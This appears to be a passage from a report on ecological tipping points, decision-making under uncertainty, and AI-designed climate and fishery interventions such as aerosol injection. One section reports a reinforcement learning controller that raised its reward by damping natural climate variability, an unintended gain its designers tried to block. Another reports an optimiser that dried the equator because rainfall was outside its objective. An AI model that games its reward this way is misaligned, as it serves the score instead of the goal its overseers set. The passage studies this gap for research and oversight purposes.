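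At Shagawa Lake in Minnesota, a wastewater plant opened in 1973 and cut the phosphorus entering the lake by 80%. According to a case summary by Jacqui Meyers, the oxygen-starved conditions had not improved by 1981, because the sediment continued to release phosphorus. Eight years is too short to tell whether such a lake will recover slowly or not at all.

Even very good data can leave a threshold's location unknown. In *Eutrophication Thresholds*, Carpenter, Foley and Turner describe an attempt to locate the thresholds of Lake Mendota in Wisconsin from 30 years of phosphorus records, which they rank among the best in the world. Assuming the chosen lake model was roughly right, the analysis gave only a 3.4% probability that the lake had no thresholds, but the range of possible values was too wide to locate them. Simulations indicated that researchers could measure a threshold precisely if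 the lake crossed it, but crossing it in the harmful direction would be an expensive disaster.

### When control makes a system fragile

Managers often try to make an ecosystem more predictable. Holling and Meffe (1996) argue in *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management* that this tends to weaken the ecosystem. By "pathology" they mean the loss of resilience that occurs when managers reduce a system's natural range of variation.

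When management weakens an ecosystem, it typically succeeds at first. An agency steadies the supply of something people want, such as timber or fish. It then cuts research and monitoring to focus on efficiency, while industries invest because they expect the supply to stay steady. Meanwhile, the ecosystem becomes less able to absorb shocks. When a crisis comes, the people who depend on the supply demand more control. Holling and Meffe's "Golden Rule" is that management should retain critical types and ranges of natural variation.

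Because the theory was loose, *The Pathology of Command and Control* (Cox, 2016) broke it into separate causal steps that researchers could test. One of Cox's examples, taken from the political scientist James Scott, is of German foresters who planted a single species of conifer and then found that birds, ants and spiders were disappearing. They put up nesting boxes, raised ant colonies and reintroduced spiders, but kept the single-species plantation that had caused the losses.

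Cox also gives reasons for caution about the theory. Managing for one goal can preserve much else that the goal depends on, which is why conservationists sometimes protect a whole habitat by protecting one species. All governance requires some control and simplification, and local communities can become trapped in short-term fixes just as central agencies can. The founding works rely on illustrative cases of failure, so they can't show how often control fails.

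Models can at least test whether the mechanism is possible. *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems* (Carpenter, Brock and colleagues, 2015) modelled a polluted lake, a harvested wild population and livestock on rangeland. In each model, managers tried to reduce fluctuations over periods of two to four years. Doing so continuously could increase the risk of crossing a threshold, so the range of safe conditions shrank. Suppressing variation can remove pressures that build tolerance to stress, and it deprives managers of information about how the system responds. The same concern could apply to automated control, since an AI controller has dampened climate variability in simulation.

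### Why recovery slows near a threshold

A system's fluctuations can indicate how close it is to a threshold. Near a threshold, the forces that return the system to equilibrium weaken, so each disturbance takes longer to fade. Scientists call this critical slowing down.

In the lake model, the lake returns to its clear state after a small disturbance at a rate of b − 2x / (1 + x²)², which falls to zero at the threshold. With b = 0.6, the rate is 0.40 when inflow is 0.05 and 0.06 when inflow is 0.1, so a disturbance lasts almost seven times as long at the higher inflow.

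Managers rarely disturb a lake on purpose to time its recovery, but weather disturbs it constantly. Two statistics then reveal the slowing:

- Variance, which measures how widely phosphorus fluctuates, rises because new shocks arrive before old ones have faded. Between the two inflows it increases almost sevenfold.
- Autocorrelation, which measures how closely each reading resembles the one before, rises because the lake retains its past disturbances for longer. For readings one time unit apart, it increases from 0.67 to 0.94.

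These figures assume many small, independent shocks whose typical size stays the same.

Analysts can use the method without knowing the true equations. Gromov and Upmann (2021), in *Dynamics and Economics of Shallow Lakes*, describe a study by Carpenter and Brock in which imaginary analysts monitored a simulated lake using an incorrect statistical model. The estimated variation in phosphorus still rose before the lake turned turbid. Contamin and Ellison (2009) tested six indicators on the same lake model and found that fast fluctuations gave the best advance warning, even with incomplete information about the lake. Whether a warning comes early enough depends partly on how quickly the system responds once managers change course. Researchers have since tested warning signals on whole lakes.

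### False alarms and missed shifts

Variance can rise for reasons unrelated to a threshold. If storms double the size of the typical shock, variance quadruples even though the lake is as resilient as before. Several wet years in a row can likewise raise autocorrelation.

A real slowdown is not always followed by an abrupt shift either. A lake with b = 0.66 has no threshold, but its return rate falls to about 0.01 at one level of inflow, even lower than in the example above. Its phosphorus would fluctuate widely and then rise steeply but smoothly, and managers could reverse the increase by cutting the inflow.

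Studies that look for warning signals only before famous collapses are biased, and can make the signals seem more reliable than they are. Boettiger and Hastings showed this bias in 2012 by simulating systems that were not approaching any threshold and selecting those that had shifted by chance. Common warning statistics gave false positives unusually often in this selected group.

Missed shifts are the bigger danger for a large intervention. A single severe storm can push a lake past its tipping point before any trend appears, and an intervention can change conditions too quickly for slowing to appear. Records are also often too short, because successive readings near the threshold are so similar that each adds little information. With b = 0.6 and an inflow of 0.1, thirty readings taken one time unit apart give about as precise an estimate of variance as two independent readings.

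Active control can also hide the signal. Suppose the operators of that lake remove some phosphorus whenever it is above its usual level and allow more in whenever it is below, which adds 0.34 to the natural return rate of 0.06. The fluctuations then look like those of a lake with half the inflow. The lake really is steadier while the operators keep working, but if their equipment fails, the lake is again close to the threshold, and the record of its fluctuations will not have shown the approach.

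Managers also cannot tell from these signals whether a shift could be reversed. A lake with b = 0.45 and an inflow of 0.052 has the same return rate as the lake with b = 0.6 and an inflow of 0.1, so under the same weather the two have the same variance and autocorrelation. Yet reducing inflow could reverse a shift only in the lake with b = 0.6. It is therefore safer to use a stopping rule that waits for rising variance alongside a fixed bound than in place of one.

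### Detectors trained on simulations

Machine learning can combine many features of a time series instead of using only one or two statistics. In 2021, Bury and colleagues trained a neural network on hundreds of thousands of simulated time series, some approaching a threshold and some not. The network estimated which of three kinds of transition, if any, a new series was approaching. It gave fewer false alarms and missed fewer transitions than variance and autocorrelation, including on systems outside its training set.

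Dablander and Bury showed in 2022 that the network's output could depend on how analysts removed the long-term trend from the data. This is a weakness because there is often no single correct way to remove it. In 2024, Huang and colleagues extended the method by training a detector for shifts caused by rapid change rather than by a slow approach to a threshold. Critical slowing down is a poor guide to such shifts. These detectors are trained on simulated shifts, so a real shift with an unfamiliar cause may not resemble any in their training data.

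Even if managers could accurately detect that a fishery is close to a threshold, they would still have to decide what quota to set. *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* (Chapman, Xu and colleagues, 2023) points out that research on warning signals has moved towards classifying systems and away from choosing actions. The paper suggests that reinforcement learning could find good strategies by training on many different simulated ecosystems, but acknowledges that systems whose conditions outside forces keep changing remain hard for any algorithm.

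### How common thresholds are

Some ecologists doubt that thresholds are a useful basis for management. In 2020, Hillebrand and colleagues examined 36 meta-analyses covering more than 4,600 measured effects of global change on natural communities. Thresholds were rarely detectable. The effects mostly became larger and more variable as the pressure increased, and some were already substantial under weak pressure. The team concluded that researchers are unlikely to be able to calculate a safe operating space, the range of pressure within which an ecosystem remains in good condition.

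In 2023, Davidson and colleagues analysed records from about 900 shallow lakes in Denmark and the United States. Although shallow lakes are the standard example of regime shifts, they found no evidence that alternative stable states explained long-term patterns in chlorophyll, a measure of algae.

Thresholds can be hard to see in pooled data. If one lake turns turbid at an inflow of 0.054, another at 0.102 and others in between, average turbidity rises gradually even though each lake shifts abruptly. Hillebrand and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and found that even modest variation in the responses could hide a threshold that was present. Their results are therefore better evidence that thresholds are hard to find than that they are rare. Long records from single sites, such as Lake Veluwe, are better suited to detecting hysteresis, but researchers tend to study and publish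 on sites where something dramatic happened.

The disagreement affects how reassuring a successful early stage is. A small stage that does little damage suggests that a slightly larger one will also do little if damage usually grows gradually, but it is much weaker evidence if hidden thresholds are common. At Lake Mendota, managers can act without settling the question, because reducing phosphorus is sensible either way. With a proposal to cool the planet, neither proceeding nor holding back is as safe, because continued warming might also cross thresholds.

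## When to wait, and what a trial can rule out

Waiting has drawbacks, but it can leave time to learn something before taking a step that nobody can undo. Two papers worked out what that chance to learn is worth. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered developing wild land, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Cost-benefit analysts commonly replace an uncertain future benefit with its average. Henry proved that this leads to too many irreversible decisions, even for a planner who does not mind risk, because it ignores the possibility of changing the plan later.

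### What waiting is worth

Suppose an AI system recommends an intervention that has a 0.7 probability of a gain of 10 and a 0.3 probability of an irreversible loss of 15. Managers could act now or run a trial first, but waiting for the trial would reduce the gain to 8.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 | 2.5 |
| Wait for a trial that reveals the bad case | 0.7 × 8 | 5.6 |
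| Wait for a trial that reveals nothing | 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 15 | 1.1 |

In the second row, managers cancel the intervention if the trial goes badly, so they never suffer the loss. The difference between the second and third rows, 4.5, is the quasi-option value. This is the value of being able to use new information before making an irreversible choice. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a formula equivalent to this:

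quasi-option value = average of the best choice in each case − best choice on average

This value is never negative, because someone who chooses after seeing the facts can do at least as well as someone who chooses before. But Fisher stresses that postponing a decision has this value only if the decision-maker learns something by waiting. In the third row, nobody learns anything, and acting now is better.

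Most real trials would fall between the two extremes. If a trial detects a share d of bad cases and never raises a false alarm, waiting is worth 1.1 + 4.5d, which exceeds 2.5 when d is above 31%. If the trial also wrongly rejects one good intervention in ten, d has to be above 44%. The case for staging therefore depends on what each stage can detect.

Nobody can estimate d or the 0.3 probability of loss for an unknown failure mode. Managers can still calculate how probable the loss must be for waiting to be better than acting now. With a perfect trial, the threshold is about 12%. They then need to judge only whether the probability is above or below that, though for a first attempt they may have little basis even for this judgment.

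Waiting can be wrong even when quasi-option value is high. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, distinguish this value from the overall benefit of waiting, which can be negative. If delay cut the gain to 3 instead of 8, even a perfect trial would be worth only 2.1, and managers should act now despite the irreversible risk.

### What a clean record proves

If nothing goes wrong in a series of trials, statisticians can calculate how high the failure rate might still be. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explain the method to surgeons. If each operation has a risk r of some disaster, the probability that n independent operations all avoid it is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for r gives the upper 95% limit on the risk:

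upper limit ≈ 3 / n, for n above 30

After 30 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 10%, and after 300 it could be as high as 1%. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from damage to a major blood vessel. The upper limit on the rate of such harm ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the series. If none of the 112 avoidance flights in the American Airlines trial had a particular fault, its rate could still be as high as 2.7%.

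This limit is a poor substitute for a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper limit out of caution can backfire when analysts use it in later calculations. If an analyst starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the expected rate after 300 clean trials is 0.33%, a third of the upper limit. Another standard way of expressing initial ignorance gives 0.17%. The paper recommends starting from all available knowledge about the risk instead, but there may be very little for a new kind of intervention.

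### Where the rule fails

The rule assumes the trials are independent. Flights on the same day share weather and forecast errors, so ten of them may provide little more evidence than one. If managers treat 300 plots in ten lakes, and failure depends on the lake, they have ten observations and an upper limit of 26% on the failure rate.

For an intervention that affects the whole planet, n is 1. The exact formula then gives an upper limit of 95% on the probability of failure, so a single success rules out almost nothing. Ten years without a failure would not count as ten trials, because each year starts with the atmosphere and ocean left by the year before.

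Slow effects cause a different problem. If only a share s of failures would show up during a trial, where someone would notice them, the limit becomes:

upper limit ≈ 3 / (n × s)

With 300 trials and s equal to 10%, the upper limit is 10% instead of 1%. If the harm takes 20 years to appear and every trial lasts five, s is zero and the trials set no upper limit, however many managers run. Longer trials help, but a climate test might have to run for many years before its effect stood out from ordinary weather. The same formula applies to unknown failure modes, where s may also be zero because nobody is measuring the variable that would reveal them.

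For effects that appear only at full scale, s is also zero. If managers raise the phosphorus inflow to 0.052 in 300 lakes like the fragile one in the previous section, with a loss rate b of 0.45, all 300 stay clear. If they then raise it to 0.06, every lake turns turbid for good. The failures aren't random, so the first stage tested the same fact 300 times. A stage without failures is therefore much better evidence for continuing at the same size than for moving to the next one.

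### Precaution

When nobody can supply probabilities, managers need another rule for choosing. The best known is the precautionary principle. Governments adopted a weak form in the 1992 Rio Declaration, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Strong forms require precaution against any serious, scientifically plausible environmental hazard.

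Under the weak form of the precautionary principle, the developer of an AI system could not oppose limits on an intervention merely because nobody had proved the intervention harmful. The strong form would require the developer to show that no plausible, serious hazard remained. A recommendation to begin stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) would fail this test, but so might a recommendation against it, because continued warming is also a plausible, serious hazard.

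Critics consider the weak form of the precautionary principle trivial and the strong form incoherent. The philosopher Steel calls this the dilemma objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. One reply is to ignore hazards below some threshold of evidence, but that does not help if the hazards of intervening and of not intervening both exceed it. Another is proportionality, the idea that the precaution should match the size of the risk. Steel considers this the key to an answer but finds the usual versions too vague.

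Stephen Gardiner proposes a narrower rule based on maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It applies only if people know nothing about the probabilities, the precaution is certain to prevent catastrophe, taking it sacrifices little, and every alternative might end in catastrophe. Refusing to release a new fish species into a healthy lake might nearly meet these conditions, but refusing stratospheric aerosol injection would not, because refusal does not guarantee a safe climate. Steel objects that these conditions make the decision easy, so the rule gives little guidance in harder cases.

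Other rules that sound equally cautious may give different answers. Minimax regret means choosing the option with the smallest possible maximum regret, where regret is how far an outcome falls short of what the best choice would have achieved. Suppose an intervention would either gain 10 or lose 8, and doing nothing would gain or lose nothing. Maximin favours doing nothing, because its worst outcome is 0 rather than a loss of 8. Minimax regret favours acting, because the greatest possible regret is 8 for acting and 10 for doing nothing. An AI system instructed to "be cautious" could give either answer, so its operators would have to specify which rule they meant.

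Stewart (2025) proves in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* that some precise versions of the principle also conflict with other plausible rules of choice. One version rules out whichever option is more likely to cause a catastrophe and permits both if they are equally likely to. If two plans for a lake are equally likely to kill all the fish but one is more likely to clear the water, this version permits both, whereas by common sense only the better plan is acceptable. Dropping the rule about ties would remove this conflict, but Stewart proves a second conflict for a version without that rule.

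These proofs require a list of possible outcomes, but not exact probabilities. Thomas Boyer-Kassem has objected that the principle matters most when outcomes are poorly defined. Stewart replies that the list can be vague and provisional, and doubts that the principle has any interesting use without one. His reply is fair for a rule that compares options by their chance of catastrophe, but bounds do not require such a list.

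### A minimum to protect

The safe minimum standard is more specific about what to protect. For wildlife, it means keeping populations and habitats large enough to make extinction very unlikely, unless the cost is unacceptably high. Bishop and Scott trace the standard to the economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup in *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*. They defend it for what they call nescience, when decision-makers do not know all the possible outcomes and cannot calculate an average outcome.

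Many economists doubt that the losses are large enough to justify such a rule. In one scenario whose assumptions favoured high values, Simpson and Craft estimated that an additional species was worth about $33,000 to drug research. That figure leaves out everything else a species does, such as keeping soil fertile. Economists also object that the standard is too conservative and that option values already account for uncertainty. Supporters answer that the standard is not absolute. Randall and Farmer, for example, would let people relax it after "a serious and searching decision process".

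For an AI system, the standard would become a constraint on the search for the best action. The system would have to discard any plan that took the fish population below the minimum. If fish were instead one term in the objective, enough extra electricity could justify losing all of them. The system would also report how much benefit was given up to meet the constraint, and people, not the system, would decide whether giving up that benefit was unacceptable.

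This protects the fish against unforeseen causes of harm if managers count the fish often enough and can act in time, but it doesn't protect species that aren't on the list. To set the minimum, managers also need some idea of where the danger begins, which may be as hard to find as the thresholds of Lake Mendota.

### Testing a plan against many futures

Robust decision making is a method for finding plans that work acceptably well in many possible futures. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as improving decisions rather than predictions. Analysts start with a proposed plan and simulate it under a wide range of assumptions. They then look for what the failures have in common, revise the plan and test it again.

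In the lake model from the previous section, an AI system that assumed a loss rate b of 0.6 would recommend a phosphorus inflow of 0.1. Testing values of b from 0.45 to 0.65 would show that the lake turns turbid if b is even 1% lower than assumed. An inflow of 0.05 keeps the lake clear across the whole range, but farms and towns can then release only half as much phosphorus.

This method would require an AI recommendation to include the conditions under which it fails. Outside analysts would need access to the AI system to test its plan on models other than the one that produced it. Even then, a plan may appear robust only because every model omits the main threat to it, such as fish that stir up mud.

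### Deciding in advance when to change course

Dynamic adaptive policy pathways are plans made of alternative sequences of actions. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) developed the method in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, using water management in the Rhine Delta of the Netherlands. For each action, planners estimate when it will stop meeting its objectives and which actions could replace it. They choose signposts, the variables to monitor, and triggers, the values at which the next action should begin.

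In one illustrative plan, the current policy begins to miss its targets after four years. Two of the four replacements would work for the rest of the century, and one would last about five years. The fourth would work unless a particular scenario occurred. Planners can choose the fourth if they also prepare a backup and watch for signs of that scenario.

An AI recommendation in this form would name a signpost, a trigger and a next action for every step, including a way to end the intervention. Each trigger must come early enough for the action to work. If winding down an intervention takes five years and the damage becomes irreversible three years after the trigger, the plan fails even if everyone follows it. An unknown failure mode may not affect any of the signposts, so planners would also need to plan for a full reassessment when something unexpected happens.

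There is little proof that such plans work better than others. Haasnoot and colleagues cite Dewar and colleagues' argument that watching one plan over time cannot prove the value of the method used to make it, unless a competing plan runs in parallel. Planners can rarely run two plans at once in a river delta, and they cannot do so for the whole planet.

### When holding back is irreversible

The arguments for waiting are much weaker if delay also causes permanent harm. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, analyse a lake where the irreversible mistake is failing to control pollution. Managers who control it can allow the pollution again if they later learn that the lake was never near a threshold, but if they do nothing and the lake crosses one, later controls may not bring it back. The value of keeping options open is then a reason to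 act early.

Supporters of cooling the planet can make the same argument, because warming may drive species extinct while researchers run trials. In the numerical example, if delay also allowed irreversible damage worth more than 3.1, acting now would be better than waiting, even for a perfect trial.

One reply is that controlling pollution leaves more options open than reflecting sunlight does. Managers can shut down a treatment plant without harming the lake, whereas suddenly ending large-scale SRM could cause a termination shock. The argument for early action therefore supports a small programme, or preparations for one, more strongly than it supports rapid full-scale deployment.

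Another reply is that people can refuse one intervention and still act in other ways. Cutting emissions also limits warming and carries less risk of an unfamiliar failure. But the right comparison is with the best alternative that people will actually carry out, so this reply is weaker if they are not cutting emissions.

Some philosophers argue that a duty to avoid causing harm outweighs a duty to prevent it. Steel rejects this argument as a defence of precautionary regulation, because a government that regulates is also acting. The distinction fits SRM better, since releasing the particles is an act and refraining is not. But countries that emit greenhouse gases help cause warming, so they cannot treat its damage as something they merely failed to prevent.

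The objection succeeds against any rule that assumes inaction is safe, so an AI system that recommends acting now should estimate the irreversible losses from delay as carefully as those from action. But the objection does not justify skipping a trial that is quick and likely to reveal a serious harm.

### Learning by intervening

Sometimes people can learn about an intervention only by carrying out part of it. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning. An oil company, for example, may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a site contains enough oil. Dependent learning strengthens the case for some development. But they point out that learning about environmental damage often doesn't require development, because biologists can study a habitat without destroying part of it.

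A risky trial would be unnecessary if such independent research could answer the question. Laboratory work and simulations can settle some questions about SRM, but the missing variables that most need an outdoor trial are also the ones whose harm is hardest to limit beforehand.

The value of a trial depends heavily on how large it must be to reveal the bad case. In the numerical example, if even a tiny trial reveals it, the trial is worth almost the full 5.6. If only a half-scale trial reveals it, and that trial does half the harm, the value falls to 5.6 − 0.3 × 7.5, or about 3.4, which is still better than acting now.

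The result changes if detection improves only gradually as the trial gets larger. Suppose a trial at 10% of full scale has a 10% chance of revealing the bad case, one at 20% has a 20% chance, and so on, with harm growing in the same proportion. The best trial is then at half scale and is worth 2.2, which is less than acting now. If the possible loss were 30 instead of 15, both options would be worse than never intervening.

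A small trial may therefore be safe mainly because it is too small to cause the effect that matters. Before approving one, managers should ask which failures it could reveal, how large those failures would have to be to be detected, and whether anyone will be measuring the right variable during the trial. An AI system's recommendation for a trial should include answers to these questions and an estimate of how much of the expected benefit comes from what managers would learn. Managers could then reject a trial that carried much of the risk of full deployment but had little chance of changing their decision.

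## Simulations of AI-designed interventions

In a climate model, researchers can repeat a global intervention dozens of times from the same starting point. AI systems now use such models to search for strategies that no person has proposed.

### Steering by feedback

Many simulations of stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) use feedback control. A program compares the simulated climate with a target and keeps adjusting the amount of aerosol. A common version works like this:

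aerosol = initial guess + k₁ × current error + k₂ × sum of past errors

The error is the gap between the actual and target temperature, and k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the program reacts. Suppose engineers expect one unit of aerosol to cool the planet by 1°C, but it cools the planet by only 0.8°C. To offset 1°C of warming, the program starts with one unit, which leaves 0.2°C of warming. As the sum of past errors grows, the program adds aerosol until it reaches 1.25 units and the error disappears, even if nobody knows why the first estimate was wrong.

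Feedback can correct for a missing variable's effects only on the quantities in the target. If the target contains only temperature, the program will not react to a failing monsoon. Feedback can also hide a problem by gradually raising the dose to keep the temperature on target. A stopping rule should therefore limit the dose as well as the temperature error.

Quan, Koll and colleagues (2025), in *Solar Geoengineering Strategies Based on Reinforcement Learning*, point out that these controllers require a lot of manual design and that nobody had used one for more than three climate objectives at once. A widely used version controls the global average temperature and the temperature differences between the hemispheres and between the equator and the poles. Such controllers keep regional temperatures fairly stable but are less effective at stabilizing rainfall.

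### An algorithm that learns where to put aerosol

Quan and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead. Every simulated month, a neural network received the state of the climate and set the aerosol concentration in seven latitude bands. They used an older climate model with a coarse grid and a simplified ocean. Carbon dioxide doubled instantly at the start of each run, which would warm the planet by 2.67°C over 30 years without aerosol.

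The network's task was to keep temperature and water close to their present-day patterns, where "water" means rainfall minus evaporation:

monthly reward = −√(temperature deviation² + water deviation²)

Each deviation is a fraction of the change that doubled carbon dioxide causes without aerosol. A perfect month scores 0, and a month with the full effects of doubled carbon dioxide scores about −1.4. At first the network chose aerosol patterns at random and scored −400 over 30 years. After 34 training runs it scored −99. The best constant strategy, which used the same amount of aerosol everywhere and at all times, scored −124. This is a modest gain over a weak baseline, and the study did not compare the network with existing feedback controllers. Both strategies left the tropics too cool and the poles too warm.

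When the task was to prevent further warming, the network kept the average aerosol concentration at about 30 milligrams per square metre throughout. In another task, the intervention began about five years after the doubling, and the network had to reverse the existing warming. The network started with almost 45 milligrams and reduced this to about 30 within ten years. Thirty milligrams roughly cancels the extra greenhouse heating, but the ocean is slow to release the heat it has already stored, and more aerosol speeds up that release.

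Staging would require the opposite order, with the smallest dose first. Quan and colleagues argue that it would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to build up aerosol that quickly while also testing the technology and its effects. They conclude that programmes to reverse warming carry a riskier incentive than programmes to prevent it. The incentive comes from the reward, which penalises every month of excess warmth but does not penalise haste. Designers could limit how much the dose may grow each year. The algorithm would then find the best strategy within that limit, and the drop in reward would be an estimate of the downside of caution.

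The network also made a small, unintended gain by slightly damping the climate's natural variability. Even an undisturbed climate fluctuates around its average and so scores below zero, which means an algorithm can raise its reward by smoothing out the fluctuations. The reward used five-year averages to discourage this, but in the task of preventing warming the network still scored slightly better than an undisturbed climate would have. In models of lakes and rangeland, damping variability can bring a threshold closer.

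The aerosol in this model stays wherever the network puts it, and its particles never grow. Real operators would choose injection rates at particular sites, and winds would carry the particles elsewhere. Reflective, an organisation that supports research on reflecting sunlight, plans to measure the effect of this simplification by running the same scenario with simulated and with prescribed aerosol. Training the network in a state-of-the-art climate model would require about 3,000 simulated years, which Quan and colleagues estimate would take two months on 2,000 processors.

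### Average temperature as the only goal

Dubey and colleagues used a different kind of search to find the cooling strategy that dried the equator. They warmed the sea surface by 4°C everywhere in an atmosphere model and let an optimiser cool five bands of ocean, centred on the equator and on 20° and 45° north and south. The model is differentiable, so a computer can calculate directly how a small change in each band would affect the result. Because weather is chaotic, these calculations become unreliable beyond about two weeks, so the optimiser chose the cooling for eight days, let the model run, and then chose again.

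Over two simulated years, the main strategy removed 92.3% of the warming over land. Leaving out small penalties for strong or rapidly changing cooling, the optimiser minimised this cost:

cost = (average temperature error)² + β × (variance of the error across land)

If half the land is 2°C too warm and half is 2°C too cold, the average error is zero and the variance is 4. This counts as a perfect result when β is 0, but receives a penalty of 2 when β is 0.5.

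With β at 0, the optimiser concentrated its cooling on the equator, under the main belt of tropical rain. The warmed climate had too much rain there, and the cooling turned this excess into a shortage of similar size. With β at 0.5, the optimiser used about 10% more cooling and spread it more evenly. The rainfall error at the equator was almost ten times smaller, although neither objective included rainfall.

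This outcome is milder than the one in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, where every omitted attribute falls to its minimum. Rainfall depends partly on where the land and sea are warm, so restoring the pattern of temperature also restored much of the rainfall. But restoring temperature does not reliably restore rainfall. In an earlier SAI simulation that Dubey and colleagues cite, a target made of the global average and two broad temperature differences did not restore rainfall until researchers added rainfall to the target. Dubey and colleagues' optimiser, with three bands instead of five, still removed about three-quarters of the land warming but did not improve rainfall.

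Dubey and colleagues recommend judging every strategy on variables outside its objective as well as those in it. An authority could easily require this check for any AI-designed plan. It works best if reviewers choose the extra variables after the designers have finished. If designers keep adjusting a plan until rainfall looks right, rainfall has in effect become part of the objective and is no longer an independent test. The check also can't cover anything missing from the model. Dubey and colleagues say theirs omits the ocean's response, the effects on radiation, the behaviour of aerosol particles, the balance of energy and the practical limits of deployment. The optimiser changed sea temperatures directly, so no side effect of the particles themselves could appear.

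When the researchers replaced the changing strategy with its average over time, the average performed just as well. This is encouraging for oversight because people can inspect five fixed numbers much more easily than a plan that changes every eight days.

### The same plan in other models

Dubey and colleagues then replayed the strategy, without adjusting it, in two other models. LUCIE is an emulator trained on past weather, and NeuralGCM combines physical equations for the movement of air with learned formulas for smaller processes. In both models, the strategy restored temperature and rainfall better than cooling all five bands by 4°C. The replay lasted only one year because NeuralGCM becomes unstable after about that long.

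The models agreed less when the optimiser ran separately in each one. In NeuralGCM it removed 92% of the land warming and cooled the band at 45° north most, as in the original model. In LUCIE it removed 82%, cooling the subtropics most and the band at 45° north least. Dubey and colleagues suspect that LUCIE performs poorly when seas are warmer than any in its training data.

The agreement between the original model and NeuralGCM is weaker evidence than it seems, because both use the same core equations for air movement. When the objective was average land temperature alone, all three models favoured cooling the equator, the strategy that had dried the region.

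More detailed climate models can disagree just as much. Brody, MacMartin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing stratospheric aerosol injection strategy optimization in CESM and UKESM*, searched for the best injection latitudes in an American model, CESM, and a British one, UKESM. The best strategy concentrated injection at low latitudes in CESM and at high latitudes in UKESM, mainly because greenhouse gases warm the two models in different patterns rather than because aerosol affects them differently. An error in ordinary climate projection can therefore lead to an error in the design of an intervention.

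Uncertainty remains even when both models use the same strategy. In *Comparison of UKESM1 and CESM2 Simulations*, Henry, Haywood and colleagues (2023) simulated one strategy in both models and found important differences in rainfall over tropical land, which also appeared with greenhouse gases alone. Brody and colleagues looked for a compromise and found that injecting at 15° and 60° in each hemisphere worked reasonably well in both models. They expect a real deployment to reduce the uncertainty about the best strategy, which is a reason to start with a plan that works acceptably in several models.

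### The forecast trap

*The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) shows that when models disagree, trusting the one that forecasts best can lead to worse decisions. The evidence comes from simulated fisheries in which the true dynamics are known.

In one simulation, striped bass and cormorants both eat three species of herring. A manager counts the bass and cormorants but not the herring. Half of the manager's utility comes from conserving cormorants, and the rest equally from catching bass and herring. The manager has to set fixed fishing levels using one of two simplified models.

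One model has the right food web, except that it treats the three herring species as one. It forecasts bass and cormorant numbers accurately, but its estimates of herring growth are less reliable because nobody counts the herring. Managing by this model gives only 38% of the attainable utility, and the populations steadily decline. The other model omits the link between bass and herring. It forecasts too many bass and too few cormorants, yet managing by it gives nearly all of the attainable utility.

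A simpler example with one species shows how this can happen. Ignoring discounting, the best policy is to keep the stock at the size where it grows fastest. That decision depends only on where the growth curve peaks, whereas the forecast score depends on the whole curve. Suppose the stock grows fastest at 50 tonnes, when it adds 10 tonnes a year. A model that predicts 20 tonnes of growth at that size forecasts badly, but it still leads to the right policy if its peak is at 50 tonnes. A model that predicts growth almost correctly at every size forecasts well, but it leads to overfishing if it puts the peak at 35 tonnes.

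Boettiger gave the manager of this fishery an initial belief of 99% in the model with bad forecasts but good advice. After a single comparison with the data, the manager switched almost entirely to the model with good forecasts. Learning from the data lowered the value of the fishery by 58% compared with using the first model throughout. With 42 candidate models instead of two, the loss was 32%.

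The manager gets no warning, because the stock and the catch are as low as the favoured model predicts. A rule to stop when observations contradict the forecast would never take effect. A fixed minimum for the fish stock could still trigger a stop, because it doesn't depend on the model's predictions.

Boettiger suggests several ways out of the trap:

- Managers can consider a wider range of models instead of narrowing the range down to the best forecaster.
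- They can try actions that none of the models recommend. Cutting the quota for a while would let the stock grow to a size where the favoured model's errors become visible, although such experiments are not always wise.
- They can look for a policy that works acceptably in many models, as in robust decision making.
- They can do without forecasts and use a rule such as raising the catch slightly after the stock grows and lowering it slightly after it shrinks.

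The examples prove that the trap exists but don't show how common it is. Boettiger expects it to be more common in complex systems that managers can observe only partly and control in only a few ways. A planetary intervention fits that description well. For SAI, the experiments with actions other than the recommended ones would take place on the whole planet.

### Reinforcement learning in fisheries

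Some reinforcement learning algorithms also do without forecasts, since they learn directly which actions bring a reward. They still need to practise, usually in a simulation. *Pretty Darn Good Control* (Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, 2023) compares such an algorithm with two standard fishing rules. Fishers catch a constant share of the stock each year under one rule, and only the surplus above a set stock size under the other.

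With a single species, the algorithm arrived at the second rule, which is probably close to the best possible. With two harvested species and a predator that eats both, it outperformed both rules and led to fewer near-extinctions. The predator was the species most often in danger, although nobody was fishing it. When the predator became scarce, the algorithm cut the catch of its prey, whereas the standard rules did not take the predator into account.

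The algorithm could do this because the predator was in the data, the model and the objective, which penalized letting any of the three species nearly die out. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues also assumed that managers count every species perfectly. They changed the model's parameters at random, typically by up to 20%, and the algorithm kept its advantage over the stock-size rule. But they retrained it after each change, so the test doesn't show how it would perform in a fishery unlike its simulator. They think real use would probably require training on many different models, which they leave to future work.

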